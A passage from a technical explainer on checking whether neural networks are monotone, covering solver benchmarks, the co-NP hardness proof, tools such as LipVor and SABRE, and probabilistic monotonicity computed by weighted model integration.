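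They tested the method on four datasets. Their networks had the highest accuracy or lowest error on each, though often by a small margin. The closest competitor among neural networks was usually the deep lattice network, which is monotone by construction.

| Dataset | Features (monotone) | Parameters | Result | Deep lattice network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending | 13 (4) | 23,112 | 68.8% correct | 67.9%, with 31,403 parameters |
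| Blog comments | 276 (8) | 8,492 | error 0.158 | 0.161, with 27,903 parameters |
| Loan defaults | 28 (5) | 8,502 | 65.2% correct | 65.1%, with 29,949 parameters |
| Chest X-rays | 4 and an image (2) | 12,792 | 66.3% correct | 65.4%, with 39,949 parameters |

The X-ray figures leave out a large pretrained network that turns each image into features. All the competitors in these tests were monotone too, so the results don't show whether requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy, or by how much.

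Checking a pair of layers with 100 units in the first layer took less than four seconds on a 48-core machine. Liu and colleagues considered exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 integer variables. A network is monotone if the product of the weights along every path from a monotone feature to the output is positive, but the check also certified networks that fail this simpler test. In one of them, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had a negative product.

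### Why no efficient method is expected

The running times above grow quickly with network size, and better engineering is unlikely to prevent this entirely. Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. It is co-NP-complete if every other problem in co-NP also reduces to it efficiently. An efficient method for checking monotonicity would therefore give one for every problem in co-NP, and few computer scientists expect such a method to exist.

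A pair of inputs that violates monotonicity proves that a network is not monotone, but its coordinates might have many digits. Wurm therefore uses a list of which units are active on each of the two inputs as the certificate. With this list fixed, all the conditions are linear, so a linear program can quickly find a matching pair or show that there is none. Finding a list that works can take much longer than checking one, because a network with 100 units has 200 across the two copies, and so up to 2²⁰⁰ possible lists.

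To show that the problem is hard, one can turn a logic puzzle into a network. In 2026 Wurm gave an explicit construction that uses only ReLU units. The puzzle is 3SAT: given a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The network has one input per variable, and the construction has four steps:

1. For each variable a with input z, compute a value for "a", which is 2(z − ½) cut off below 0 and above 1, and a value for "not a", which is 2(½ − z) cut off in the same way. At most one of them is positive.
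2. For each clause, add up the values of its three parts and cut the sum off at 1.
3. Add up the m clause values, subtract m − 1, and apply ReLU. Call the result g.
4. Add one more input t between 0 and 1, and output ReLU(g − t).

Since no clause value exceeds 1, g can be positive only if every clause value is positive. Each clause then contains a part with a positive value, and making all of these parts true solves the puzzle. So if the puzzle has no solution, g and the output are zero everywhere, and the network is monotone in t. A solution gives an input with g = 1, where the output falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1. A program that decides whether the network is monotone in t would therefore also determine whether the puzzle has a solution. The network is small, with about 1,200 units for 100 variables and 400 clauses.

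This result concerns the worst case. Trained networks need not resemble encoded puzzles, and solvers handle many of them quickly. Wurm also concludes that checking monotonicity is exactly as hard, in this sense, as certifying that small changes to an input don't change a network's decision. Verification tools have been used on that problem for a decade, and the same solvers can check monotonicity.

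### Networks with smooth units

The problem is probably even harder for networks of sigmoid units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve. Wurm shows that it is ∀ℝ-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities holds for all real numbers. The class ∀ℝ contains co-NP and is probably larger. The result is only a lower bound, so it leaves open how much harder the problem is and whether any algorithm can always decide it.

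Methods for smooth networks are therefore incomplete. Liu and colleagues suggest dividing the range of each unit into intervals and replacing the unit's slope on each interval with its lowest or highest value there. As with the boxes mentioned earlier, a proof of monotonicity remains valid, but a monotonic network can fail the check if the intervals are too coarse.

*A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) presents LipVor, an algorithm that computes the slope at individual points and how far around each point the slope must stay positive. For example, if the slope is 0.5 at some point and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, it must stay positive everywhere within 0.5/2 = 0.25 of that point. LipVor adds points until the balls around them cover the whole domain, or until it finds a point where the slope is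 below a small tolerance ε.

LipVor needs a limit on how fast the slope can change, which Polo-Molina and colleagues calculate from the weights. It covers activation functions with continuous second derivatives, such as the sigmoid and tanh, but not ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. It can certify only strict monotonicity, because the ball has zero radius wherever the slope is zero. LipVor therefore cannot certify a network with a plateau, even though a plateau does not violate monotonicity.

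The networks in their tests were tiny. One had ten tanh units and predicted the temperature of a heated rod from position and time. LipVor found its first counterexample after 22 steps. After 700 steps it had found 36 and certified 66.2% of the domain. The researchers retrained the network with a penalty at the counterexamples, and LipVor then certified the whole domain in 581 steps. The other network had two layers of five units and scored job applicants on four psychological ratings. LipVor certified it after 423 steps.

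Four inputs may be close to LipVor's practical limit, because the number of points it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case. With the applicant network's limit on slope changes, 0.91, and a tolerance of 0.1, the worst-case formula gives about 34,000 points for four inputs and more than four trillion for ten. The actual run needed far fewer points than the formula allows, but an improvement of that size would not make it practical to check a network with 20 features.

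### Larger networks and paired runs in 2026

Verification tools now handle much larger ReLU networks, at least for narrower questions. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) checked a 92,481-parameter industrial wildfire detector that an aircraft uses to judge infrared images. A stronger fire signal should never lower the detector's score. They added an artificial fire to each of 2,011 real background images and let the fire's intensity vary from one to two times its original level. The tool settled every case within five minutes on one processor, proving the property for 56% of the images and finding counterexamples for the other 44%.

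These queries are fast partly because only one number, the intensity, varies. The engineers added a layer that turns this number into a complete image for the detector. As in the Collins benchmark, the tool compares each score only with the known score at the starting point, so it can miss violations between two stronger signals. In the example network, every input above 0.3 has an output above f(0.3) = 0.3, so a check anchored at 0.3 would pass, although the output decreases as the input rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The 56% is therefore an upper limit on the share of images for which the score never falls as the fire grows.

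To prove monotonicity over all pairs, a tool must compare two runs of the network, and most fast verifiers do this poorly. They save time by calculating a range for each unit instead of its exact behaviour. Suppose the network is a single ReLU unit, x and x′ both lie between 0 and 1, and x′ is larger than x by at most 0.1. Separate ranges for the two runs only show that each output is between 0 and 1, so their difference could be anything from −1 to 1. Tracking the difference directly shows that the output rises by between 0 and 0.1, which proves monotonicity.

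*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea in a verifier named SABRE. SABRE keeps a range for the difference between the two runs at every unit. If the ranges are too loose for a proof, it picks a unit and treats a positive and a negative difference there as separate cases, which tightens the ranges in both. On 817 problems, SABRE solved more than methods that split on whether a unit is active in one run.

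Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on global robustness, which requires similar inputs to have similar outputs everywhere in the domain. They did not test monotonicity, but the method looks well suited to it because the sign of the input difference is known in advance. SABRE's proofs are valid, but it may fail to prove a property that holds, so it cannot replace an exact solver when a definite answer is needed.

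### What a bare "no" leaves out

A solver can stop once it finds one violating pair, so its result does not show how many others there are. The example network decreases over a fifth of its range, but the result would be the same for a network that decreased only between 0.7000 and 0.7001. In the experiments of Sivaraman and colleagues, 1.4% of test points in the income data belonged to a pair that violated monotonicity in capital gains, compared with 99% in the heart disease data for its two features. A solver would report both networks as not monotone. Finding the largest drop instead of any drop would show how bad the worst violation is, but not how common violations are.

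The pair may also describe people who couldn't exist. A lender's domain might allow ages from 18 to 90 and up to 60 years of work experience, which would include 20-year-olds who have worked for 40 years. A solver is as likely to return one of them as a typical applicant. Sivaraman and colleagues searched around training examples partly because an arbitrary counterexample may look nothing like the data.

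The lender can rule out impossible combinations by adding a condition, such as that years of experience can be at most the person's age minus 14. This still allows 70-year-olds in their first year of work. Such applicants are very rare, so a violation among them affects almost nobody, while the same violation among 30-year-olds with five years of experience could affect thousands. The solver treats both violations alike because the inequalities only specify which inputs are possible. To account for the difference, the lender has to specify how likely each input is.

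## Monotonicity stated as a conditional probability

Once a lender has specified how likely each input is, we can ask how likely two randomly drawn inputs are to have outputs in the right order, given that one input is below the other, instead of asking only whether the network is monotone. This probability distinguishes a network that decreases over a fifth of its range from one that decreases only between 0.7000 and 0.7001. Similarly, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, estimate the proportion of cases that violate a fairness requirement, whereas traditional verification returns a single counterexample.

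### The general form

Morettin and colleagues state requirements in the form

P(postcondition | precondition, system) ≥ k.

In words, when the precondition holds, the output meets the postcondition with probability at least k. The system can be a network or another model, including one with random outputs. Unlike a yes-or-no specification, this one includes a prior and a threshold k. The prior is a probability distribution over inputs that describes where the system will operate, and k sets how many exceptions are acceptable. Morettin's project page, *Probabilistic formal verification of AI/ML systems*, gives the example of a bank that uses a model of the population to check its lending decisions for discrimination.

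A conditional probability is a ratio:

P(precondition and postcondition) / P(precondition).

Inputs that fail the precondition count in neither the numerator nor the denominator. In the earlier collision-avoidance example, suppose that 2% of encounters involve a slow, distant aircraft, and that 1.9% involve one and get a score below 1,500. The conditional probability is then 1.9/2 = 95%, whatever the network does in the other 98% of encounters.

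### Drawing two inputs

For monotonicity, Morettin and colleagues use the precondition x < x′ and the postcondition f(x) < f(x′), so the requirement is

P(f(x) < f(x′) | x < x′) ≥ k.

The left side is the monotonicity probability. The prior describes only one input, so it is self-composed like the network, by multiplying its density by that of a renamed copy. This makes x and x′ independent draws from the same population, like two applicants picked at random.

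Take the example network with a uniform prior on the interval from 0 to 1. Each pair (x, x′) is a point in the unit square, and the pairs with x < x′ fill half of it, an area of 0.5. Of the six combinations of pieces in the previous section's table, four contain violating pairs. In each of the four, the violating pairs fill half of a square with side 0.2, which has an area of 0.02. The total is 0.08, so the share of ordered pairs that violate monotonicity is

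0.08 / 0.5 = 16%,

and the monotonicity probability is 84%. The network passes with k = 0.8 and fails with k = 0.9.

If the falling piece has width w instead of 0.2, with the same slopes and enough room on either side, the share of ordered pairs that violate monotonicity is 4w². For the network that decreases only between 0.7000 and 0.7001, that is one in 25 million.

The 16% differs from the share of the domain where the slope is negative, which is 20%. The gap can be much larger. Suppose a network rises with slope 1 except in the middle 1% of the domain, where it falls by 1. About half of all ordered pairs then violate monotonicity, because almost any input before the drop has a higher output than any input after it. By contrast, a fine ripple of height 0.005 on the line y = x can make the slope negative on nearly half of the domain. Only inputs less than 0.01 apart can then have outputs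 in the wrong order, and such pairs make up about 2% of ordered pairs. Morettin and colleagues describe one of their results as a share of the input domain's volume, although the probability they define is a share of ordered pairs.

Neither figure measures the share of inputs that belong to at least one violating pair. In the example network, the inputs in such pairs are all those above 0.4, or 60% of the domain. A monotonicity probability of 84% therefore does not mean that 84% of applicants are unaffected.

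With independent uniform draws, the two inputs are a third of the range apart on average. In the example network, 21% of the ordered pairs at most 0.1 apart violate monotonicity, and no pair more than 0.4 apart does. An applicant who compares this year's score with last year's is comparing two close inputs. To measure how often close pairs violate monotonicity, the engineer can add x′ − x ≤ 0.1 to the precondition. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes a requirement of this kind, called probabilistic Lipschitzness. If two independent draws are close together, their outputs should with high probability differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs.

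In experiments, the measured violation rate also depends on how the pairs are chosen. In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), unconstrained models violated monotonicity on 38.5% to 40.4% of test pairs, some of which came from an adversarial search. On random perturbations alone, the same models had violation rates of 8.6% to 13.7% in one setting and 31.9% to 40.5% in another.

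### Randomness in the model instead of the inputs

Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, had already attached a probability to monotonicity, but theirs describes the model and not the inputs. They study networks that take an input x together with a latent variable z, which the model draws at random from a normal distribution. Each value of z gives a different function of x. For every pair x₁ ≤ x₂ in the range of interest, they require

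P(f(x₁, z) > f(x₂, z)) ≤ ε.

Their printed formula has ≥ where this one has >. No model could satisfy that version with ε below 1, because when x₁ = x₂ the two outputs are always equal. Their explanation in words uses the weak inequality, so they presumably meant the formula above.

The definition allows exceptions over z because z is a normal variable and occasionally takes extreme values, for which the network may produce garbage. A guarantee covering every z would be meaningless or unachievable. The definition allows no exceptions among the inputs, so it requires no prior over them. An ordinary network has no z, so the probability for each pair of inputs is either 0 or 1. The requirement then reduces to plain monotonicity and cannot distinguish rare violations from common ones.

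The bound also applies to each pair separately. Suppose every function sampled from the model has a narrow dip at a random place, covering 1% of the input range. A given pair is in the wrong order only if the dip falls on its larger input, which happens about 1% of the time. The model therefore satisfies the requirement with ε = 0.01, even though none of the sampled functions is monotone.

Dvijotham and colleagues use the same z for both outputs, whereas in the self-composition of Morettin and colleagues, each copy of a random system makes its own draw. Consider the model f(x, z) = x + z, with x between 0 and 1 and z drawn from a standard normal distribution. For any fixed z, f increases with x, so the model never violates monotonicity when z is shared. With separate draws, the noise puts the outputs of about 41% of ordered input pairs in the wrong order.

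To test their method, Dvijotham and colleagues trained a model on cumulative distribution functions, which never decrease. They divided the input range into windows of width 0.02 and found upper and lower limits on the output in each window that hold with probability at least 99%. They did not compute the probability for pairs. The limits generally rose as the input increased, which is consistent with monotonicity but doesn't prove it, because an output can fall while staying between two rising limits.

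### Strict or weak inequality

Morettin and colleagues' formula uses the strict inequality f(x) < f(x′), so it counts a tie as a failure. For ReLU(x − 0.5) on the interval from 0 to 1, a quarter of ordered pairs have both inputs below 0.5, so both outputs are zero. The monotonicity probability is therefore 75% under the strict inequality and 100% under the weak one, f(x) ≤ f(x′). For a constant network, the probabilities are 0% and 100%. The example network has no flat piece, so ties have probability zero and both inequalities give 84%.

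A strict result of 75% is hard to interpret alone because the other 25% of pairs could be tied or in the wrong order. Subtracting the strict result from the weak result gives the share of ties.

The choice between x ≤ x′ and x < x′ in the precondition matters when a feature takes only a few values. Suppose 80% of applicants have no late payments. Two random applicants then both have none 64% of the time. If the precondition is x ≤ x′ and the other features are the same, these pairs consist of identical inputs, which always pass the weak test. They would raise the monotonicity probability of even a badly wrong network, whereas the precondition x < x′ excludes them.

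### One feature or several

With several features, x < x′ means that x is lower in all of them. A high probability for the joint test does not show that each feature acts in the right direction. Let f = x₁ − 0.1·x₂ on the unit square, where the output should rise with both features. If an ordered pair differs by d₁ in the first feature and d₂ in the second, the outputs are in the wrong order when d₁ < 0.1·d₂. Under the uniform prior, d₁ and d₂ are independent, each with density 2(1 − d). For a given d₂, the probability of a violation is

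1 − (1 − 0.1·d₂)² = 0.2·d₂ − 0.01·d₂².

The average of d₂ is 1/3 and the average of its square is 1/6, so the overall probability of a violation is 0.0667 − 0.0017 = 6.5%. The joint monotonicity probability is 93.5%, even though raising x₂ alone always lowers the output. When the inputs are tested separately, the monotonicity probability is 100% for x₁ and 0% for x₂.

If we replace 0.1 with a smaller number, the joint figure approaches 100% while the figure for x₂ stays at 0%. The coordinate-by-coordinate argument from the previous section therefore helps only when every probability is exactly 100%. Otherwise, the engineer needs a separate figure for each feature.

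A test of monotonicity in a single feature compares two inputs that agree in all the other features. Two independent draws from a continuous prior agree this way with probability zero, so the conditional probability is 0/0. The usual solution is to draw the other features once, use them in both inputs, and then draw two values for the feature being tested.

There are two natural ways to draw matching pairs under a population prior, but only one under the uniform prior that Morettin and colleagues use for this test. Suppose 90% of applicants are salaried and 10% are self-employed. If we draw the employment status once for each pair, 10% of the pairs are self-employed. If we draw two whole applicants and keep the pairs that match, salaried pairs outnumber self-employed ones by 81 to 1, so only 1.2% are self-employed. The first method seems better because each group counts in proportion to its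 size.

If the other features can differ between the two inputs, the probability doesn't measure monotonicity. The function x₁ + 10·x₂ always rises with x₁. But if we draw two inputs uniformly and require only that the second has the higher x₁, the second output is lower 47% of the time, because the order depends mostly on x₂. Alif and Afrin (2026), in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, prove that this rate approaches one half as the weight on x₂ grows.

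They also show how misleading it is in practice. On the Adult income data, a network that was monotone by construction and an ordinary network both had a rate of 29.1%. The lowest rates, 6% to 15%, came from networks trained to reduce this rate, but these networks violated monotonicity on nearly the whole domain.

### Which prior

Suppose again that the example network's input measures the quality of a payment record. The share of violating pairs depends on how many applicants fall into each band of the range. If applicants are spread evenly within each band, the share of violating pairs equals the share of applicants between 0.4 and 0.8 multiplied by the share above 0.6.

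| Prior | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | Monotonicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 84% |
| Mostly poor records | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| Mostly good records | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 64% |
| All on the falling piece | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a population prior, the probability thus measures how often the order is wrong among the people the lender actually sees. Software reliability engineers call such a distribution an operational profile. With a uniform prior, the probability is the share of all admissible pairs whose order is wrong. Morettin and colleagues use a uniform prior when the specification contains no better information. In their income example, they had learned a population model from data but switched to the uniform prior when checking monotonicity, on the grounds that this property should hold whatever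 the population.

The uniform prior is not neutral, though, because it depends on the bounds the engineer chooses for the box. If we extend the example network's domain from 1 to 2 and let the output keep rising with slope 1, the number of ordered pairs quadruples but no new pairs violate monotonicity, so the monotonicity probability rises from 84% to 96%. Switching from income to the logarithm of income would also change the result.

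Alif and Afrin measured how much the prior matters on six datasets. They used federated learning, in which several data owners train a network together without pooling their data. Each dataset had two to four features with a required direction. The table gives the share of inputs, not pairs, at which at least one slope had the wrong sign. The last column counts only clearly wrong slopes, those with a size of at least 0.1 units of the network's raw output per standard deviation of the feature.

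| Dataset | Test data | Uniform over the box | Uniform, clearly wrong slopes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 5% | 26% | 4% |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 61% | 87% | 46% |
| German credit | 2% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Heart disease | 49% | 50% | 27% |
| Income in ten US states | 5% | 26% | 10% |
| Synthetic data | 10% | 12% | 5% |

For both income datasets, the uniform figure is about five times the figure for real people. One reason is that the box extends to the most extreme values in the data, such as very large capital gains, so much of its volume contains almost nobody. Results also varied widely between training runs. For Adult, the 26% figure had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

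A result for one prior can give a bound for another. Alif and Afrin point out that if the uniform density is nowhere more than r times the population density, the uniform share of bad inputs is at most r times the population share. For pairs of inputs to a network with one feature, the factor is r². With r = 10, if 0.01% of applicant pairs violate monotonicity, at most 1% of pairs do under the uniform prior. If the box contains regions with no applicants, r is infinite and the argument gives no bound.

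The right prior is often unknown. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, address this for image classifiers under random noise. They search a set of admissible noise distributions for the one that gives the lowest probability of a correct answer, and report that probability. They prove that if the set contains every distribution, this probability equals the worst case over individual inputs.

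The same happens with monotonicity. If a ReLU network with one input decreases anywhere, a prior concentrated on a piece where it decreases gives it a monotonicity probability of 0%, as in the last row of the first table. The minimum over all priors is therefore either 0% or 100%, which again only shows whether the network is monotonic. A pessimistic prior is informative only if the engineer can rule out some populations.

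### The score or the decision

A classifier computes a score and compares it with a cut-off to reach a decision. The monotonicity probability can refer to the order of the scores or of the decisions, where accepting ranks above refusing. With a cut-off of 0.5, as in the earlier credit example, the two decisions are in the wrong order when x lies between 0.5 and 0.7 (accepted) and x′ between 0.7 and 0.9 (refused). This happens in 8% of ordered pairs, so the probability is 92% for decisions, compared with 84% for scores. With a cut-off of 0.3, it is 100% for decisions, because the dip never takes the score below the cut-off.

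A guarantee about the decision, which may be what matters to an applicant, holds only while the cut-off stays the same. If the lender raises the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.5 in a recession, the violations appear even though the network has not changed. A guarantee about the score covers every cut-off, as well as uses of the score that need no cut-off, such as setting an interest rate.

The weak inequality is essential for decisions. A sensible rule that accepts everyone above 0.5 gives both members of a pair the same decision in half of all ordered pairs, so its strict monotonicity probability is only 50%.

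Many classifiers pass their raw output, the logit, through a sigmoid to turn it into a probability. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so it never changes which of two outputs is larger, and the monotonicity probability is the same with or without it. Morettin and colleagues can therefore omit the sigmoid, which has no exact encoding, from the formula.

### How often and how far

The monotonicity probability counts violations regardless of their size. If we multiply all the outputs of the example network by 1,000, the largest drop grows from 0.2 to 200, but the probability is still 84%. Similarly, a braking-distance estimate that falls by a centimetre where it should rise counts the same as one that falls by 300 metres.

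With a tolerance τ, the postcondition becomes f(x) ≤ f(x′) + τ, so only drops larger than τ count as violations. For the example network, the violating share is then 4(0.2 − τ)², which falls from 16% at τ = 0 to 4% at τ = 0.1 and to zero at τ = 0.2. The last column of the table from Alif and Afrin shows the same effect for slopes. Ignoring slight slopes reduces the share of bad inputs on Adult from 26% to 4%, but nearly half of the COMPAS domain still counts as bad.

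Wurm argues for measuring the size of violations of non-interference, the requirement that a secret input has no effect on the output. A trained network will usually fail this requirement, but typically by too little to matter, and practitioners want a limit on the effect. A tolerance on the size of the effect permits small violations everywhere, while a threshold k below 1 permits large ones in a small part of the domain.

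Rare violations can be large. Alif and Afrin trained some networks with penalties and counterexamples until less than 0.2% of the domain violated any requirement. A search still found violations of 63% of the requirements it tested, with slopes between −0.10 and −0.19, which are clearly wrong on Alif and Afrin's scale.

### When a probability of 1 means monotone

Morettin and colleagues say that setting k = 1 recovers ordinary yes-or-no verification. For monotonicity, this is true if the network is continuous, the inequality is weak, and the prior gives every open region of the domain positive probability.

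A monotone network has no violating pairs, so its monotonicity probability is 1 under any prior. Conversely, suppose there is a violating pair, with x below x′ and f(x) > f(x′). Because f is continuous, small changes to both inputs leave the first output larger than the second. If the two inputs agree in one of the chosen features, we can move them slightly apart in it without leaving the box. So there are small regions near x and x′ such that every input in the first is below every input in the second and has a higher output. Both regions have positive probability, so two independent draws land in them with positive probability, and the monotonicity probability is below 1. The same argument works for a single feature when the two inputs share the other features.

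The result can fail if any of the conditions is missing:

- A function that equals x everywhere except at x = 0.5, where it is 0, is not monotone. But a random draw hits 0.5 with probability zero, so its monotonicity probability is 1. ReLU networks are continuous and cannot do this.
- Under the strict inequality, ReLU(x − 0.5) gets 75% even though it never decreases. Nor does a strict result of 100% prove strict monotonicity. The function x₁·x₂ on the unit square gets 100% for x₁, yet it stays level in x₁ when x₂ = 0.
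- If all applicants have records below 0.6, the example network gets 100%, and the lender learns nothing about the dip that starts there.

No threshold below 1, however close, has the same meaning. The network with the dip between 0.7000 and 0.7001 is not monotonic, but it passes with k = 0.9999999.

### Whether to tolerate rare violations

A network can be monotone everywhere and still be useful, so one argument for tolerating violations, that some requirements cannot hold everywhere, doesn't apply to monotonicity. The argument fits Morettin and colleagues' example of a classifier that must never change its decision when the input changes slightly. Inputs right next to the boundary between two classes always break this rule, so the only realistic goal is to make such cases rare.

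Another argument for tolerating exceptions comes from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which proposes probabilistic robustness on the premise that rare events cause a disproportionate share of the accuracy loss and complexity of worst-case requirements. If the same were true of monotonicity, a lender could gain accuracy by accepting a few exceptions. Alif and Afrin found little sign of this on their six datasets, where monotone networks ranked cases about as accurately as unconstrained ones. Tolerating exceptions is more useful to someone who has to judge an existing network and cannot replace it.

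Zhao argues that in an environment without attackers, it is enough to keep the risk below a threshold. Standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and DO-178C for aviation software already set such thresholds according to how critical the system is. But those thresholds limit failures per hour or per use, while a monotonicity probability is measured over random pairs of inputs. An aircraft's braking estimator receives one real input per landing, and a violating pair doesn't show which of its two estimates is wrong, or by how much. So a monotonicity probability of 99.9% does not imply one dangerous estimate per thousand landings.

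Tolerating rare violations makes little sense against an adversary, because the prior describes inputs from ordinary use and an attacker chooses inputs to cause a violation. A malware writer needs only one way to lower the detector's score by adding content. If one pair in 25 million violates monotonicity, random testing will probably miss it, but a solver can find it. Liu and colleagues call the deliberate search for a violating pair "monotonicity attacking".

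A single wronged person can also object, since good average results don't excuse giving a better-qualified applicant a lower score. Even if an error affects only one applicant in 100,000, a lender with five million applicants a year wrongs about 50 of them.

Those 50 may also have something in common. Suppose a network gets the effect of income backwards for every self-employed applicant, and they make up 1% of the population. If each pair shares one draw of the other features, the monotonicity probability for income is 99%. If the engineer instead draws whole applicants and keeps only the pairs that match on those features, it is 99.99%. The lender can reveal the problem by adding "self-employed" to the precondition, which lowers the probability to 0%, but only if someone thinks to check that group.

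## Computing the probability by weighted model integration

The 16% in the previous section came from plotting a tiny network's violating pairs in a square and adding up the areas they cover. Weighted model integration (WMI) extends this calculation to larger networks, more features and non-uniform priors. It uses the same two-copy formula as an SMT solver, but the solver stops at the first violating pair, while WMI finds every region of such pairs and computes the probability of each.

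### From counting to integrating

WMI extends weighted model counting, an older method for formulas that have only true-or-false variables. A model counter counts the combinations of true and false that satisfy such a formula. For "a or b", there are three. Weighted model counting gives each combination a weight, normally the product of one weight per variable, and adds up the weights of the combinations that satisfy the formula. If a is true with probability 0.3 and b, independently, with probability 0.6, the three combinations have weights 0.18, 0.12 and 0.42. Their sum, 0.72, is the probability that "a or b" is true.

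Counting doesn't work for a wage or a speed, which can take infinitely many values. *Probabilistic Inference in Hybrid Domains by Weighted Model Integration* (Belle, Passerini and Van den Broeck, 2015) therefore also allowed linear inequalities in the formula and replaced the count with an integral. *Approximate Counting in SMT and Value Estimation for Probabilistic Programs* (2014) independently proposed a similar measure without weights and focused on estimating it.

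A truth assignment marks each true-or-false variable and each inequality in the formula as true or false. It is consistent if some values of the variables fit all the marks at once, which an SMT solver's arithmetic procedure can check. The numbers that fit a consistent assignment satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they form a polytope. The weighted model integral of a formula Δ with a non-negative weight function w is

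WMI(Δ, w) = Σ_μ ∫_μ w(x) dx,

where μ runs over the consistent truth assignments that satisfy Δ, and each integral covers the polytope that belongs to μ. Any two assignments disagree about at least one mark, so no solution counts twice.

If the formula has no numerical variables, this sum is a weighted model count. If it has only numerical variables and the weight is 1 everywhere, the sum is a volume, or an area when there are two variables. The 16% came from a calculation of this kind.

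Belle and colleagues give an example with a true-or-false variable p and a number x between 0 and 10. The weight is 0.1 if p is true and 2x if p is false. Integrating the weight over x from 0 to 10 gives 1 if p is true and 100 if p is false. The weighted model integral is the sum, 101, so p is true with probability 1/101. If p is false, the probability that x is at most 3 is 9/100, because the integral of 2x from 0 to 3 is 9.

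In this original version, weights were attached to individual variables and inequalities, and a solver had to list every satisfying assignment. *Efficient Weighted Model Integration via SMT-Based Predicate Abstraction* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2017) introduced a more general definition to overcome these limits. In current versions, the weight can be any function built from integrable pieces and if-then-else conditions.

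### The conditional probability as a ratio

The last step of that example divided one weighted model integral by another. The same division gives the probability that a postcondition holds, given the precondition:

P(postcondition | precondition) = WMI(precondition ∧ postcondition, w) / WMI(precondition, w).

The symbol ∧ means "and". Both formulas also include the formula of the network. The weight w is the prior density, and it doesn't have to integrate to 1 because any constant factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

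In *A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024), the developer writes the formula for the system, and a verifier, such as a regulator, supplies the property and the prior. This prevents the developer from choosing a prior that puts little weight on the inputs where the network fails.

The integrals run over the inputs only. The formula also has variables for the hidden units and the output, but equations fix their values for any given input. The solutions therefore have zero volume in the space of all the variables, so integrating over that space would give zero. Within each polytope, the extra variables are linear functions of the inputs, so a solver can eliminate them by substitution before integrating.

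### The steps for monotonicity

To compute a monotonicity probability, an engineer and a WMI solver go through six steps:

1. Write the network as a formula, unit by unit.
2. Write the prior as a weight function with polynomial pieces.
3. Self-compose both, so that there are two copies of the network and the weight of a pair is w(x)·w(x′).
4. Add the precondition x < x′ and the postcondition f(x) < f(x′).
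5. Enumerate the polytopes in which the combined formula holds.
6. Integrate the weight over each polytope, add up the results, and divide by the total for the precondition alone.

The network's formula is the one from the first section. The prior is new, since an SMT solver doesn't need one. Morettin and colleagues learn it from data as a density estimation tree, which is a decision tree that outputs a probability density. Each branching point tests whether a feature is above some threshold, or whether a yes-or-no feature is true. Each leaf gives the same density to all the inputs that reach it. For their income example, they trained such a tree on data for 10,000 artificial people, covering sex, hours, experience and wage. The network took only the last three as inputs, but they included sex in the prior because they also wanted to check the network for discrimination.

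The earlier prior with mostly poor payment records is a density estimation tree with a single question. It puts 85% of applicants between 0 and 0.4 and spreads the other 15% evenly above that, so

w(x) = 2.125 if x ≤ 0.4, and 0.25 otherwise.

A tree like this fits into the formula easily, because its question is itself a linear inequality.

Program analysts already used self-composition, described earlier, to check whether software leaks secrets, which also requires comparing two runs. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems*, call the operation "cloning" and give the full ratio for monotonicity, with the cloned network in both the numerator and the denominator.

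We can check the tree prior against the earlier result. In every violating pair of the example network, both inputs are above 0.4, so the pair has weight 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The violating pairs cover an area of 0.08, which gives 0.0625 × 0.08 = 0.005. Dividing by 0.5 gives a 1% probability of a violation, consistent with the 99% monotonicity probability in the earlier table.

### Enumerating fewer regions

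The tree's split at 0.4 also divides the square of pairs into more regions. With the network alone, each input lies on one of three pieces, and six combinations are possible when x < x′. The split increases the number of intervals to four, which allows ten combinations. Every threshold in the prior and every unit in the network can add regions in this way.

A solver can often leave some inequalities undecided. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin et al., 2025) illustrates this with a formula that requires at least one of N conditions to be true. There are 2ᴺ − 1 ways to assign true or false to all the conditions so that the formula holds. But once one condition is true, the others don't matter, so the solver needs only N cases, one for each condition that could be the first true one. With 10 conditions, that is 10 regions instead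 of 1,023.

Solvers can also reduce computation by using the structure of the weight function. Spallitta, Masina and colleagues (2023) found in *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* that an earlier solver ignored the weight's if-then-else structure and so split regions in which the weight didn't change. Their method adds this structure to the formula, so that the solver tests a condition in the weight function only where the result affects the weight.

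The denominator is usually simpler than the numerator. The condition x < x′ doesn't involve the network's output, so Morettin and colleagues compute the denominator first, from the prior alone. For one continuous feature it is always 0.5, since two independent draws are equally likely to be the larger. With several features, the solver has to compute it, because correlation between features changes how often one input is below another in all of them.

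### The example network with more good records

Suppose good payment records are more common than poor ones, and the density of applicants is 2x on the interval from 0 to 1. Then there are twice as many applicants around 0.8 as around 0.4. The weight of a pair is 2x · 2x′ = 4xx′.

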